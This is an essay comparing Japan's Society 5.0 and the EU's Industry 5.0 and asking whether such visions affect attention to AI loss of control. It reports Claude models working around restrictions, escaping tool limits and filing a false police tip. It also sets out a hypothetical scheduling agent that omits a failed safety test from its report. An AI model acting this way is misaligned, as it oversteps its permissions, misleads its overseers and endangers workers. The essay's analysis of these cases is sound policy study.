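# How Society 5.0, Industry 5.0 and similar numbered visions shape national AI governance

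## What Society 5.0 and Industry 5.0 are

Society 5.0 and Industry 5.0 are numbered visions, which are accounts of a coming stage of society or industry that a government or other institution names by its place in a sequence. Japan's cabinet adopted Society 5.0 in January 2016 as a goal for the country, describing a human-centred society that merges digital and physical space. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, published Industry 5.0 in January 2021 as a vision of human-centric, sustainable and resilient industry. Artificial intelligence has a large part in both visions, and Japanese and EU officials have linked their AI policies to them.

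### Where the numbers come from

The numbering began in Germany, where "Industrie 4.0" appeared in 2011 as a project within the national high-tech strategy. The four stands for a fourth industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and computers, that would come from machines and products exchanging data over networks. According to the European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021), the policy brief that launched the European successor, the German project began with social and ecological aims as well as economic ones, including a largely stable number of production jobs and carbon-neutral factories. In 2013 Acatech, Germany's academy of engineering sciences, presented a research agenda for the project, built on the Internet of Things, the network of objects that carry sensors and report data.

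Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2016 under the name "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The Japanese government's science council had already discussed it in the Cabinet Office's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), which listed Germany's Industry 4.0, the United States' Advanced Manufacturing Partnership and "Made in China 2025" as attempts to lead a "so-called fourth industrial revolution". The council observed that all three applied information technology to manufacturing. Japan had a shrinking and ageing population, and the council also wanted connected systems in health care, transport, finance and public services. It called this effort Society 5.0.

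Sources disagree about who coined the name "Society 5.0". The Commission's brief credits Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, with presenting the concept in 2016, while the Japanese government credits its own plan. The dates fit the government's account better, since the council's report of December 2015 already has "Society 5.0" in a section heading. Keidanren later promoted the idea enthusiastically. Its *Society 5.0* described Japan as a country in unprecedented crisis, with few births and low growth, and for that reason capable of drastic change.

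### Society 5.0

Japan's fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 22 January 2016, introduced Society 5.0. Each of these plans sets the direction of Japanese research policy for five years. The Cabinet Office's current web page, *Society 5.0*, lists four earlier stages: the hunting society (1.0), the agricultural society (2.0), the industrial society (3.0) and the information society (4.0). The standard definition of Society 5.0 is a human-centred society that reconciles economic development with solving social problems, through a system that closely integrates cyberspace and physical space.

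The council's 2015 report describes more concretely what daily life would be like. The council also called its goal a "super smart society", in which people receive the goods and services they need, in the right amount and at the right time, whatever their age, sex, region or language. Robots and AI would work alongside people and tailor services to each user. Ministries and companies would first improve eleven separate systems, including intelligent transport and the energy supply chain, and then connect them through a common platform. The council warned that once digital and physical systems are so closely joined, a cyberattack can do serious damage in the real world. It also expected AI, robots, neuroscience and regenerative medicine to affect "human existence itself", and called for rethinking how society relates to technology.

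The design is a loop between physical space and cyberspace. MEXT (2023), Japan's ministry of education and science, explains the "fusion" of the two spaces as gathering data in the physical world and storing it in cyberspace, for instance on supercomputers. Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office show the remaining steps. Sensors collect information about the environment, the operation of machines and people. AI analyses the resulting mass of data, and the results return to physical space as valuable information, proposals and instructions to machines. The Cabinet Office contrasts this with the information society, in which people had to search through large amounts of data themselves and found the work a burden.

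The Cabinet Office's description of Society 5.0 contains a tension that matters for AI policy. In the English account of the loop, AI that exceeds human abilities finds the best results and feeds them back into the physical world. Yet the government also promises, in a line quoted by the business magazine Raconteur, that AI and robots will not control people. Nothing in the loop secures this promise. A person can refuse a proposal from the AI, but an instruction sent straight to a machine may not leave anyone a decision to make. Someone who has to check a result that no human could have reached also has little to check it against. The two statements can both be true if someone decides who may overrule the system and how.

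The promise may also have had a milder purpose. An interviewee in the Raconteur article worries about nursing homes where the rich keep human carers and everyone else gets "conveyor belt-type services by robots". This worry is about dignity and money, and a government could fully address it without considering machines that resist correction. Yuko Harayama, who sat on the Cabinet Office's science council, described the official position in similarly broad terms in an interview with Hitachi: "Digitalization is a means, but we humans must remain central actors."

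The vision has also changed. In March 2021 the cabinet adopted the Sixth Basic Plan, which redefined Society 5.0 as a sustainable and resilient society that keeps people safe and lets each person pursue their own form of well-being. The Cabinet Office now describes the method as a "digital twin", a working copy in cyberspace of every element of society, which planners can redesign before they change the original. Citizens are to have a central role in the decisions. Official texts differ on how central AI is to the vision. The Cabinet Office's current English page does not mention AI, but in the slides AI drives the loop, and the government's 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, in Digital Watch's copy, link AI directly to Society 5.0.

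The Cabinet Office's undated working paper *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿* ("The Society 5.0 to aim for") acknowledges that ordinary people find Society 5.0 difficult to picture and that few could explain from experience how it differs from Society 4.0. This vagueness makes it easy to keep the name while changing what it covers.

### Industry 5.0

Industry 5.0 had a more modest start than Society 5.0, which first appeared in a plan that the whole Japanese cabinet adopted. Three officials in the Commission's research department, Maija Breque, Lars De Nul and Athanasios Petridis, wrote the 2021 brief after two online workshops in July 2020 with research organisations and funding agencies. A Commissioner wrote the foreword, but under a standard notice on the opening pages, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the Commission's.

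Breque and her colleagues began from a complaint. Over its ten years of life, they argued, Industry 4.0 had drifted away from its original social and ecological principles and towards digital technology and AI as means to efficiency. They gave industry three aims beyond profit:

- **Human-centricity** puts the needs of workers at the heart of production. Technology should adapt to the worker, and it must not infringe the worker's privacy, autonomy or dignity.
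- **Sustainability** means production within the limits of the planet, with less waste and energy use and more recycling.
- **Resilience** is the ability of industry to withstand shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic and to keep critical infrastructure going through them.

Industry 5.0 "complements and extends" Industry 4.0. It keeps the sensors, data and AI but uses them for a wider range of purposes. Despite its number, it is not meant to be read as "a chronological continuation of, or an alternative to" the older idea. Proposed uses in factories include exoskeletons that would make heavy jobs possible for more people and AI that would guide workers through specialised tasks. In Factory2Fit, an EU-funded research project, workers tried out and helped design changes to production in a virtual factory, and early results pointed to gains in both productivity and well-being.

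The brief does touch on control over AI. In a passage on skills, it calls for everyone to have a basic understanding of how AI works, which it says would be "a first requirement" if humans are to remain in control of so powerful a technology. It also says every worker should be able to obtain an explanation of an algorithm's decision and to object if the decision offends their dignity. These safeguards are for people who use or work under a tool, and they would help little if the tool itself began to evade its operators. That possibility was remote from the factories the brief described, where firms were adopting digital technology gradually and some small ones still kept client records in a paper card file.

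In November 2023, the Commission set up a "community of practice" for Industry 5.0, which now has more than 350 members. In March 2026, it showed them a prototype tool for organisations to assess themselves against the three aims. The European Commission's current web page, *Industry 5.0*, also lists policies into which the Commission has built important elements of the vision, including the "European approach to AI", the policy to which the EU's AI Act belongs. The list does not establish whether the vision influenced that law.

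### Two different counts

The shared "5.0" suggests that Tokyo and Brussels have reached the same point on one scale. They count different things.

| Number | Japan's sequence of societies | The sequence of industrial revolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hunting and gathering | Steam power |
| 2 | Farming | Electricity and mass production |
| 3 | Industry | Electronics and computers |
| 4 | Information | Networked production (Industrie 4.0) |
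| 5 | Merged digital and physical space (Society 5.0) | No fifth revolution: wider aims for the fourth (Industry 5.0) |

Breque and her colleagues noticed that Japan's numbering of societies doesn't match the numbering of industrial revolutions. Japan's first two societies cover everything up to the end of the eighteenth century, before any industrial revolution, and its third covers the first two industrial revolutions and part of another. The two visions also differ in subject, since Society 5.0 is about a whole country, including its hospitals, farms and schools, while Industry 5.0 is about production and the people who work in it.

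"Human-centred" therefore means different things in the two visions. In the Japanese texts it mostly means that services reach everyone and suit each person's needs, with citizens taking part in decisions. In the European brief it means that the job fits the worker. Neither meaning requires that people be able to stop an AI system that does something they did not want, although neither rules it out. Both visions also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the spread of general-purpose AI systems that write software and act on the internet by themselves. Most current concern about control is about these systems.

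### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. The two are often discussed together, but either can occur alone. A misaligned program that its maker can switch off is still under control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that people could also lose control through a "pure malfunction", a breakdown without misalignment.

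Stix and colleagues compared a range of definitions of loss of control and found that experts disagree on, among other things, whether control can be regained. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, reserves the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition, which would include an AI system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions. Stix and colleagues also rated twelve scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, and arrived at three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and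 perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They advise looking less at the inner workings of an AI system, which researchers still understand poorly, and more at its surroundings: where it operates, how it can affect the world, and what it has permission to do. Society 5.0 would expand all three, because the plan is to join transport, energy and manufacturing on one platform and let AI send instructions to machines. It is therefore fair to ask how the AI would be controlled, though this does not make the plan reckless.

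A recent case shows mild misalignment. In October 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on what its Claude models had done during tests and internal work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It had got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. It had also submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, including one on a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it landed on a site about unsolved murders and filled in a form to say it might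 have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Nobody at Anthropic intended a false tip in a murder case, so the episode fits the plain definition of misalignment. It was not a loss of control, because the company could still stop the model and change its training. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, it was a deviation at most. There is also no evidence of a hidden motive. Researchers at Anthropic use a narrower term, "agentic misalignment", for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. The Philadelphia model may have just carried out a loose assignment with bad judgement. Anthropic described most of the incidents in its report as "persistence", in which Claude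 cannot complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". It judged the real-world impact minimal. The habit still deserves attention because restrictions are one of the main ways people direct machines.

The likelihood of anything worse is still disputed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the science with advice from a panel nominated by more than thirty countries and international bodies, including Japan and the EU. A law firm's summary of the report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, says loss of control could follow if AI systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. According to Computer Weekly, the report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control and that the evidence did not show when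 or how they might. But Bengio and colleagues also warned that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treated this as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

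Much of what governments call AI risk is separate from the risk of losing control of AI. A recruitment program that marks down women is biased, and a camera network that tracks citizens invades their privacy, yet both may do exactly what their owners want. Misuse, such as a fraudster using AI to write scam messages, requires a system that follows instructions. Job loss follows from AI that works well. An AI system under perfect control could cause all of these harms, and a law against them may do nothing about a system that escapes control. Bengio and colleagues similarly class loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use and from "systemic" risks such as effects on employment, and they leave bias and privacy to other assessments. They also treat risks to human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to make their own choices, as a systemic risk. The language of Society 5.0 and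 Industry 5.0 is closest to this category, and a reader can easily mistake a promise to protect human autonomy for a promise to keep AI under control.

Regulators and testing bodies divide limited staff and money among these risks, and they do so differently. According to the October review, South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such differences could have many causes, including the strength of a country's AI industry, its alliances and perhaps its government's official vision of the future. Do visions like Society 5.0 and Industry 5.0 change how much attention governments give to loss of control and misalignment?

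## The view that these visions crowd out concern about losing control of AI

One view is that these visions cause concern about losing control of AI to receive less attention, funding or legislation than it otherwise would, and that this is harmful. On this view, a government that has announced the next stage of society will put its effort into getting there and give little attention to a danger that counts against going at all. This can happen without anyone hiding the danger, since an official may know that AI could escape human control and still find no heading in the plan under which to raise it.

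This argument combines ideas from science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Most of the scholars behind these ideas were writing about harms other than losing control of AI, so applying their work here requires some care.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

The central idea is the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a good future that institutions keep repeating and acting on. The term comes from Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Jasanoff later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible.

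The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of nuclear power, a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment", while the South Korean state promoted "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement, and Jasanoff and Kim trace the difference to these two imaginaries. This is a good precedent for the crowding-out view, since the technology and the shocks were much the same in both countries. It also limits that view, because the American imaginary was itself about control. Depending on its content, an imaginary can put the fear of a runaway technology at the centre of policy.

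Not every official vision becomes an imaginary. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), in *Shaping the future*, reviewed 306 papers that use the concept and found much interest in visions that never take hold. Plans in Sweden to remove carbon dioxide from the air, for instance, had strong support from technical experts and some policymakers but little resonance in wider society. Society 5.0 may be in a similar position. The cabinet backs it and it reappears in plan after plan, but according to the Japanese government's own working paper, ordinary people find it hard to picture. Because officials write AI policy, a vision held mainly by officials could still affect it, but they could also drop such a vision more easily than the theory suggests.

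### How national strategies make AI look inevitable

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, applied the concept to the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. Japan was not in their sample. They read official documents published between 2017 and 2021 and focused more on how governments argued than on the measures themselves.

Bareis and Katzenbach found much the same story in all four countries. Governments begin by presenting AI as a historic force, either a break with everything before it or the latest in a line of great revolutions. Either way, AI seems to arrive by itself and people can only adapt. Governments then argue that competition makes delay dangerous. The German government, for example, warned in its high-tech strategy that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The story ends with an uncertain future, full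 of hopes and risks, which gives national leaders something to do. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this ending fits badly with the beginning, because it is hard to see what a leader could decide about an unstoppable force. Leaders are left to stay ahead in the race or catch up.

French leaders promised a humanist AI that would serve medicine and clean transport, while the Chinese government wanted AI to monitor society and keep it stable. Each government backed its vision with money, rules and new organisations. Bareis and Katzenbach expect this to produce "lock-in", in which an option becomes a promise, the promise becomes a requirement, and politicians who made it lose face if they turn back. They add that resistance, lawsuits or the fall of a government can interrupt the process. Lock-in remains a prediction in their paper, because they read the strategies too soon after publication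 to see whether it happened.

### The argument step by step

Applied to Society 5.0 and Industry 5.0, the argument consists of five empirical claims. The last is much harder to test than the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. A numbered sequence makes the next stage look certain. | Officials and citizens think a numbered stage no more certain than the same future without a number. |
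| 2. Policymakers therefore ask how to arrive, and stop asking whether to go or on what terms. | Plans state conditions for going ahead, and governments give up parts of the vision when the conditions fail. |
| 3. Risk becomes a matter of public acceptance. | Officials change or delay a risky technology even when the public is content with it. |
| 4. Dangers that would make arrival undesirable have no place in the plan. | A plan names loss of control and gives someone the power to act on it. |
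| 5. Governments therefore do less about loss of control than they otherwise would. | Comparable governments without a numbered vision do no more, or one government does much more while its vision stays in force. |

The argument is most persuasive in explaining why concern about loss of control would suffer more than concern about other risks. Bias fits easily into a plan for a human-centred society, because engineers can correct a recruitment program that marks down women, and doing so brings the country closer to its goal. Society 5.0, however, depends on AI that analyses data from the whole country and sends instructions back to machines, so doubting that people could correct such a system means doubting the design itself. An official can treat bias as a task within the plan, but accepting concern about loss of control might mean slowing down or building something else. Lock-in makes this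 worse, because changing course becomes harder with every promise and investment.

There is little evidence on whether numbering a vision makes it seem inevitable. *Reframing sociotechnical imaginaries* (Vicente and Dias-Trindade, 2021) found "future essentialism" at the core of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, meaning roughly that its promoters treat one particular future as settled. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of companies that want to build AI with general human abilities, describes how imaginaries make choices that could have gone otherwise look natural. A number could plausibly add to this effect, since five follows four, but it isn't necessary, because the American and French strategies presented the future as inevitable without counting stages. The Commission's Industry 5.0 brief even denied that Industry 5.0 was the next chronological step. A simple experiment could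 test whether numbering matters by showing people the same future with and without a number and asking how likely they think it is.

In Denmark, the language of inevitability weakened within a few years, which counts against the claim that governments stop asking whether to proceed. *The need for speed*, an analysis of Denmark's official papers on digitalisation from 2015 to 2020, found the language of the Fourth Industrial Revolution and of unavoidable acceleration. Around the middle of 2018, however, officials began to give more weight to values other than economic ones and shifted from writing about adapting to technological development to writing about influencing it.

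The phrase "on what terms" also makes the claim too strong, because both 5.0 visions consist largely of terms, such as dignity, well-being and sustainability. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that these terms describe what the new stage should be like but not what would make a government stop.

### Japan's ethics committees

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) is the closest study of how Japan handled risk under Society 5.0. James Wright, an anthropologist, analysed official reports and policy documents from 2014 to 2023. In 2021 Wright also held roughly hour-long interviews, in English, with three experts who had sat on the committees that wrote Japan's AI principles.

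In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a professional association, drew public anger with a journal cover depicting a robot maid as a young woman with a broom. The society set up an ethics committee, which published guidelines in 2017 that did not mention sexism. One committee member said the guidelines should assure the public that researchers "are not mad scientists". The society also told its members that it had no pressing plan to check anyone's research against the guidelines. It thus treated a complaint about researchers as a problem of communication with the public, as the crowding-out argument predicts.

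Wright finds three uses of ethics in the wider history:

- **Easing acceptance.** Officials fund research on the "ethical, legal and social implications" of a technology, known as ELSI. In Japan this work tends to come after the engineering and to serve it, by helping the results into use.
- **Gaining influence.** Japan presented its principles at the OECD, the G7 and the G20, partly to lead international discussion and partly, Wright suggests, to be seen at home to lead.
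- **Looking ahead to science fiction.** The guidelines of 2017 referred to the cartoon robot Astro Boy and asked future AI systems to follow the rules themselves. If the serious problems belong to machines that do not exist yet, today's developers can carry on as before.

Wright sees Society 5.0 as what connects these uses. The government's 2019 principles call for an "AI-Ready Society", one that has adapted to the use of AI. Once officials treat the arrival of AI as settled, ethics can do little except ease its adoption. Wright calls the result national-scale "ethics-washing", the use of fine principles to put off real constraints.

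In one interview, an expert who helped draft principles for the communications ministry recalled that the group split over loss of control. Computer scientists expected AI to grow beyond human control one day, while legal scholars insisted that people had to stay in charge. To reach agreement, the drafters chose abstract wording and soft law, which carries no legal penalty. The ministry's 2017 guidelines for AI research included "controllability" among their nine principles, but ruled out, in capital letters, any use of the text as a basis for regulation.

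This refutes the strict form of the claim that such dangers have no place in the plan. The plan included the danger but gave it no force. The expert also attributes the vague text to a disagreement among specialists, which is not the explanation the crowding-out view needs. A committee with the same split might well have written the same vague text in a country with no vision of the future.

Wright's history gives several other causes that have little to do with Society 5.0. ELSI first appeared in a Japanese policy document in 2004, twelve years before the vision. Japan has long preferred state-encouraged self-regulation in other areas of science and technology. One interviewee traced the phrase "AI network society" to a struggle among three ministries over which should own AI. Another recalled a proposal to prohibit military AI, in line with the pacifist article of the constitution. Committee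 members found the proposal too political, and it was dropped for the sake of international agreement.

The study is limited as evidence for this view. It includes only three interviews, all conducted before ChatGPT was released. It doesn't compare Japan with another country, and Wright says that Japan's approach reflects global trends. Most importantly, Wright's complaint is about present inequality. Women made up only 13.8 per cent of the members who wrote the 2019 principles, which envision a society without gender barriers. Wright says Japanese officials thought too much about machines of the distant future, which is nearly the opposite of saying that Society 5.0 made them forget such machines.

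These studies can show how governments talk about risk, but they are less suited to showing the effects of that talk. Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, which Jasanoff founded, explains in its *Methodological Pointers* that comparisons of imaginaries do not necessarily look for causes that hold across cases. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, similarly concludes that national strategies make some risks more visible than others, but that their effect on implementation needs further evidence. Establishing that a numbered vision causes governments to do less about loss of control would require comparing countries over time.

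### Pictures of catastrophe

The main objection to the crowding-out view is that the fear of losing control of AI is also a vision of the future. People who warn of uncontrollable AI also have institutions, public performances and a story about what comes next. Jasanoff's definition covers only desirable futures, but the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard accepts that dark visions can enter the shared imagination, and gives *Frankenstein* as an example. Leaders can use dark visions too. According to Bareis and Katzenbach, a bleak scenario makes people more willing to accept unwelcome decisions and presents politicians as saviours. A defender of Society 5.0 could therefore argue that stories of catastrophe crowd out visions of a better future.

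Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, treat three rival accounts of AI risk even-handedly, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with human extinction, warns that a misaligned superintelligence would disempower or destroy humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", holds that more technology can solve any material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present injustice, wants affected communities to shape research and to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the texts by the future each describes, the social order each presents as desirable, the role of science, and how much choice people have.

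Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three manifestos are deterministic. Each presents a future that is fixed unless the world adopts the remedy it proposes, whether a global "off switch", free markets or community control. In their view, this narrows the range of policies that governments consider. Calling the manifestos deterministic seems too strong, because "Disaster will follow unless governments halt development" is a conditional forecast that leaves governments a choice, unlike a sequence in which the next stage arrives whatever anyone does. Three manifestos are also a small sample, and manifestos tend to be more categorical than the movements behind them. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers, a gap that also weakens the crowding-out argument.

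Oldenburg and Papyshev propose "pragmatic" governance, in which officials record what AI systems actually do, run small trials and revise the rules. They treat scenarios of catastrophe as hypotheses to test. One objection is that some disasters give no warning until it is too late. They respond by citing nuclear regulation in the United States, where officials learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island and also modelled rare events in advance. They leave open whether the comparison holds, since an AI catastrophe might allow no second attempt. It does not hold for the worst cases, because nobody can revise the rules after a permanent loss of control. Any learning has to come from milder failures.

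The objection succeeds against using the theory to dismiss a claim. Calling extinction an imaginary does not show that it is unlikely, just as calling Society 5.0 an imaginary does not show that it is mistaken. Bareis and Katzenbach borrow a remark from the media scholar Vincent Mosco that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". The theory can help explain why an imaginary spreads and whom it serves, but determining whether AI systems will resist correction requires evidence from tests and incidents.

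A researcher could find out whether Society 5.0 reduced attention to loss of control without knowing how likely loss of control is, just as one can study why a town neglected its flood defences without predicting the next flood. Anyone who calls that reduction a mistake is also assuming that the danger is serious enough to deserve the attention. Experts still dispute that assumption, which needs technical evidence to support it.

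### The opposite complaint

A separate claim is that talk of extreme risk crowds out attention to present harms. Wright repeats it in a footnote about the rhetoric of existential threat. An early version appears in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020), which compares policy documents with two surveys of AI researchers that had 98 and 86 usable responses. Researchers preferred to define AI by what a system does technically. Policymakers defined it by comparison with human thinking and behaviour, which suits hypothetical future machines better than systems already in use. City employees in an earlier study, for instance, did not count automatic licence-plate readers as AI. Krafft and colleagues infer that regulation may neglect such systems, but they did not measure how regulators spend their time.

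The two complaints are easily confused because both say that a distant future distracts from something urgent. The complaint against numbered visions is that the promise of a good society displaces the fear of losing control. The opposite complaint is that this fear displaces concern about bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Evidence for one therefore doesn't support the other. A government that talked about little except runaway AI would confirm the worry about present harms but would be a counterexample to the worry about numbered visions.

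Both complaints also rest on the assumption that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another, which is not always true. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Britain's AI Security Institute as working on deception by models and loss of control as well as on misuse and bias. So a long passage on fairness in a Japanese or European plan does not by itself show that the vision crowded out concern about loss of control. That would take evidence that work on control shrank, or failed to grow, because of the vision.

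## The view that human-centred visions leave room for that concern

The opposing view rests on the word "human-centred". A government that promises a society centred on people has committed itself to keeping people in charge, and an AI system that people cannot correct would break that promise. Loss of control therefore doesn't need a separate heading in the plan, because it is one of the ways the plan could fail, and a state that believes in its vision should want to prevent it.

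Defenders of Society 5.0 and Industry 5.0 usually make this argument about harms other than loss of control, or about AI policy in general. They seldom apply it to loss of control, and it is less certain that the argument holds there.

### How defenders describe Japanese policy

In *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, an overview for privacy professionals, Terakawa and Sanz trace Japan's AI policy to Society 5.0. They conclude that intrusive AI is "naturally unacceptable" under the vision because it threatens people's safety and security. They similarly reject unfair bias because it hinders individual happiness. A system that evaded its operators would seem to fail the same standard. Terakawa and Sanz found no Japanese policy on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), but expected the broader principles to apply to it. Two ministries have since added AI agents to their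 guidelines for business, which still present Society 5.0 as Japan's aim.

In two reports for the American think tank CSIS, Hiroki Habuka, a law professor at Kyoto University, explains why Japan relies so little on prohibitions. *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7* stresses that the government's 2019 principles aim to achieve dignity, inclusion and sustainability through AI, rather than to restrict AI to protect those values. The later report, *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, adds that Japanese policy gives priority to public trust, which should encourage people to adopt AI.

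This gives the government a reason to care about control, since people will hesitate to hand work to machines they cannot rely on. But people can also trust a system whose misbehaviour they haven't noticed, which weakens this reason. Habuka also explains that enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has occurred, while EU authorities can act when a company skips a required process. Enforcement after harm has occurred would be too late if the harm were a permanent loss of control.

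### AI as part of a system

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, defended Society 5.0 in a 2026 article for Asia Times. Krikke observes that much of the Western debate is about the machine itself and whether it will become conscious, surpass human intelligence or escape human control. Society 5.0 instead makes AI one part of a larger system, the loop between physical space and cyberspace. Krikke compares this to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating to reach the desired level. AI likewise "may optimize the means, but it does not determine the ends", which are social goals such as health, mobility and safety. Since capability is spread across many specialised parts, no single AI needs general intelligence. If Krikke is right, Society 5.0 contains no independent mind that could take control.

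However, Krikke describes what the planners intended, which does not determine how a system will behave. An AI system that chooses only how to reach a goal can still choose methods its owners would have forbidden. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, worked around restrictions to finish tasks people had given them.

Spreading AI through a whole society may also make it harder to control. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, argued this ten years before Krikke's article, with much the same picture of AI. In *「ＡＩ研究開発ガイドライン」へむけて* ("Towards 'AI research and development guidelines'"), a submission to a government conference, Hori (2016) described AI as many "intelligence amplifiers" embedded invisibly in daily life. Hori nevertheless called controllability the most important of four proposed guidelines, because AI can learn and change itself and because complex connections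 between many AI systems can produce results that nobody predicted. Hori cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and put human extinction at the top of a table of seventeen anxieties about AI.

Hori's slides define a controllable system as one whose operation people can control and whose evaluation function they can change. The evaluation function is the measure of success the system works towards, so the definition covers correcting an AI system's aims as well as switching it off. Hori doubted that people could directly control every AI system in society and proposed "guardian AI" to watch the others. But someone would still have to be able to correct the guardians. Still, Hori shows that a person can see AI as part of a system and take loss of control seriously.

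Japanese officials had already raised the subject. In April 2016, three months after the cabinet adopted Society 5.0, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, was expected to present eight principles for AI research to the G7. The *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, included "controllability of the AI network system by humans" among the eight. Safety and ethics had separate principles, and the ethics principle covered human dignity. The draft guidelines that followed, as presented by Tsuchiya (2018), kept the principle of controllability and listed a human-centred society as the first of their basic philosophies.

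This is good evidence that a human-centred vision can include concern about control. It is weaker evidence about Society 5.0, because the ministry was pursuing its own vision. According to the OECD policy database entry *AI R&D Guidelines*, the goal was a human-centred "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live in harmony with AI networks.

### Four senses of "human-centred"

Whether a human-centred vision protects human control depends on what officials mean by the phrase. They use it in several senses, and it helps to separate four:

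- **Welfare:** AI should make people's lives better. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, in *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), want AI to expand human abilities and help diverse people pursue their own well-being.
- **Rights:** AI must not infringe people's rights. According to National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, the government's 2019 principles define human-centricity by the rights in Japan's constitution. The European Commission's Industry 5.0 brief similarly wants fundamental rights to be "binding principles" for industry.
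- **Decision:** A person takes part in each decision. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and Japan's 2026 plan uses the terms human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in the lead".
- **Correction:** Humanity keeps the ability to correct or stop AI, including AI that acts against people's wishes.

Only the correction sense is directly about loss of control, and official definitions of "human-centred" tend to omit it. Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, in its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), lists three elements of human-centricity: respect for dignity, rights and law; benefits for everyone; and a final human decision on "the scope and conditions for utilizing AI". The third comes closest to the correction sense, but people who decide where to use an AI system may still be unable to stop it later.

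In their guidelines for business, the two ministries call for "controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", citing unintended AI behaviour as a reason. But they place this under "Safety". Their "Human-Centric" section covers dignity, manipulation, disinformation, inclusion, support for users and the environment. Japanese officials therefore included concern about control in their guidance without relying on the phrase "human-centred".

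### A factory scheduling agent

An imaginary factory shows how some of the four senses can apply without the others. The company uses an AI agent to plan shifts, production and maintenance, and has told it to deliver each week's orders on time. The workers like the agent, which gives parents the shifts they ask for, moves people off heavy tasks before they tire, and explains its choices. The company obeys every labour, privacy and safety law, and a supervisor approves each day's schedule.

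One night the brake on a metal press fails an automatic test, which the company added as a precaution and the law does not require. A repair would stop the line for two days and delay the orders. The agent leaves the failed test out of its morning summary and keeps the press in the schedule. The supervisor reads the summary and approves the plan, and nobody is hurt.

| Sense | Does the factory meet it? | Why |
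|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Yes, by any measure the company has | The workers are content and unhurt, although they face a risk they do not know about. |
| Rights | Yes | The company has broken no law, and the agent has treated nobody unfairly. |
| Decision | In form only | The supervisor approved the schedule without the fact that mattered most. |
| Correction | Not until someone finds out | The supervisor can stop the agent but has no reason to. |

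This would count as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, because the company could switch the agent off once it discovered the omission. Humanity would still have the ability to stop AI, but that ability would be of no use at this factory for as long as the omission lasted.

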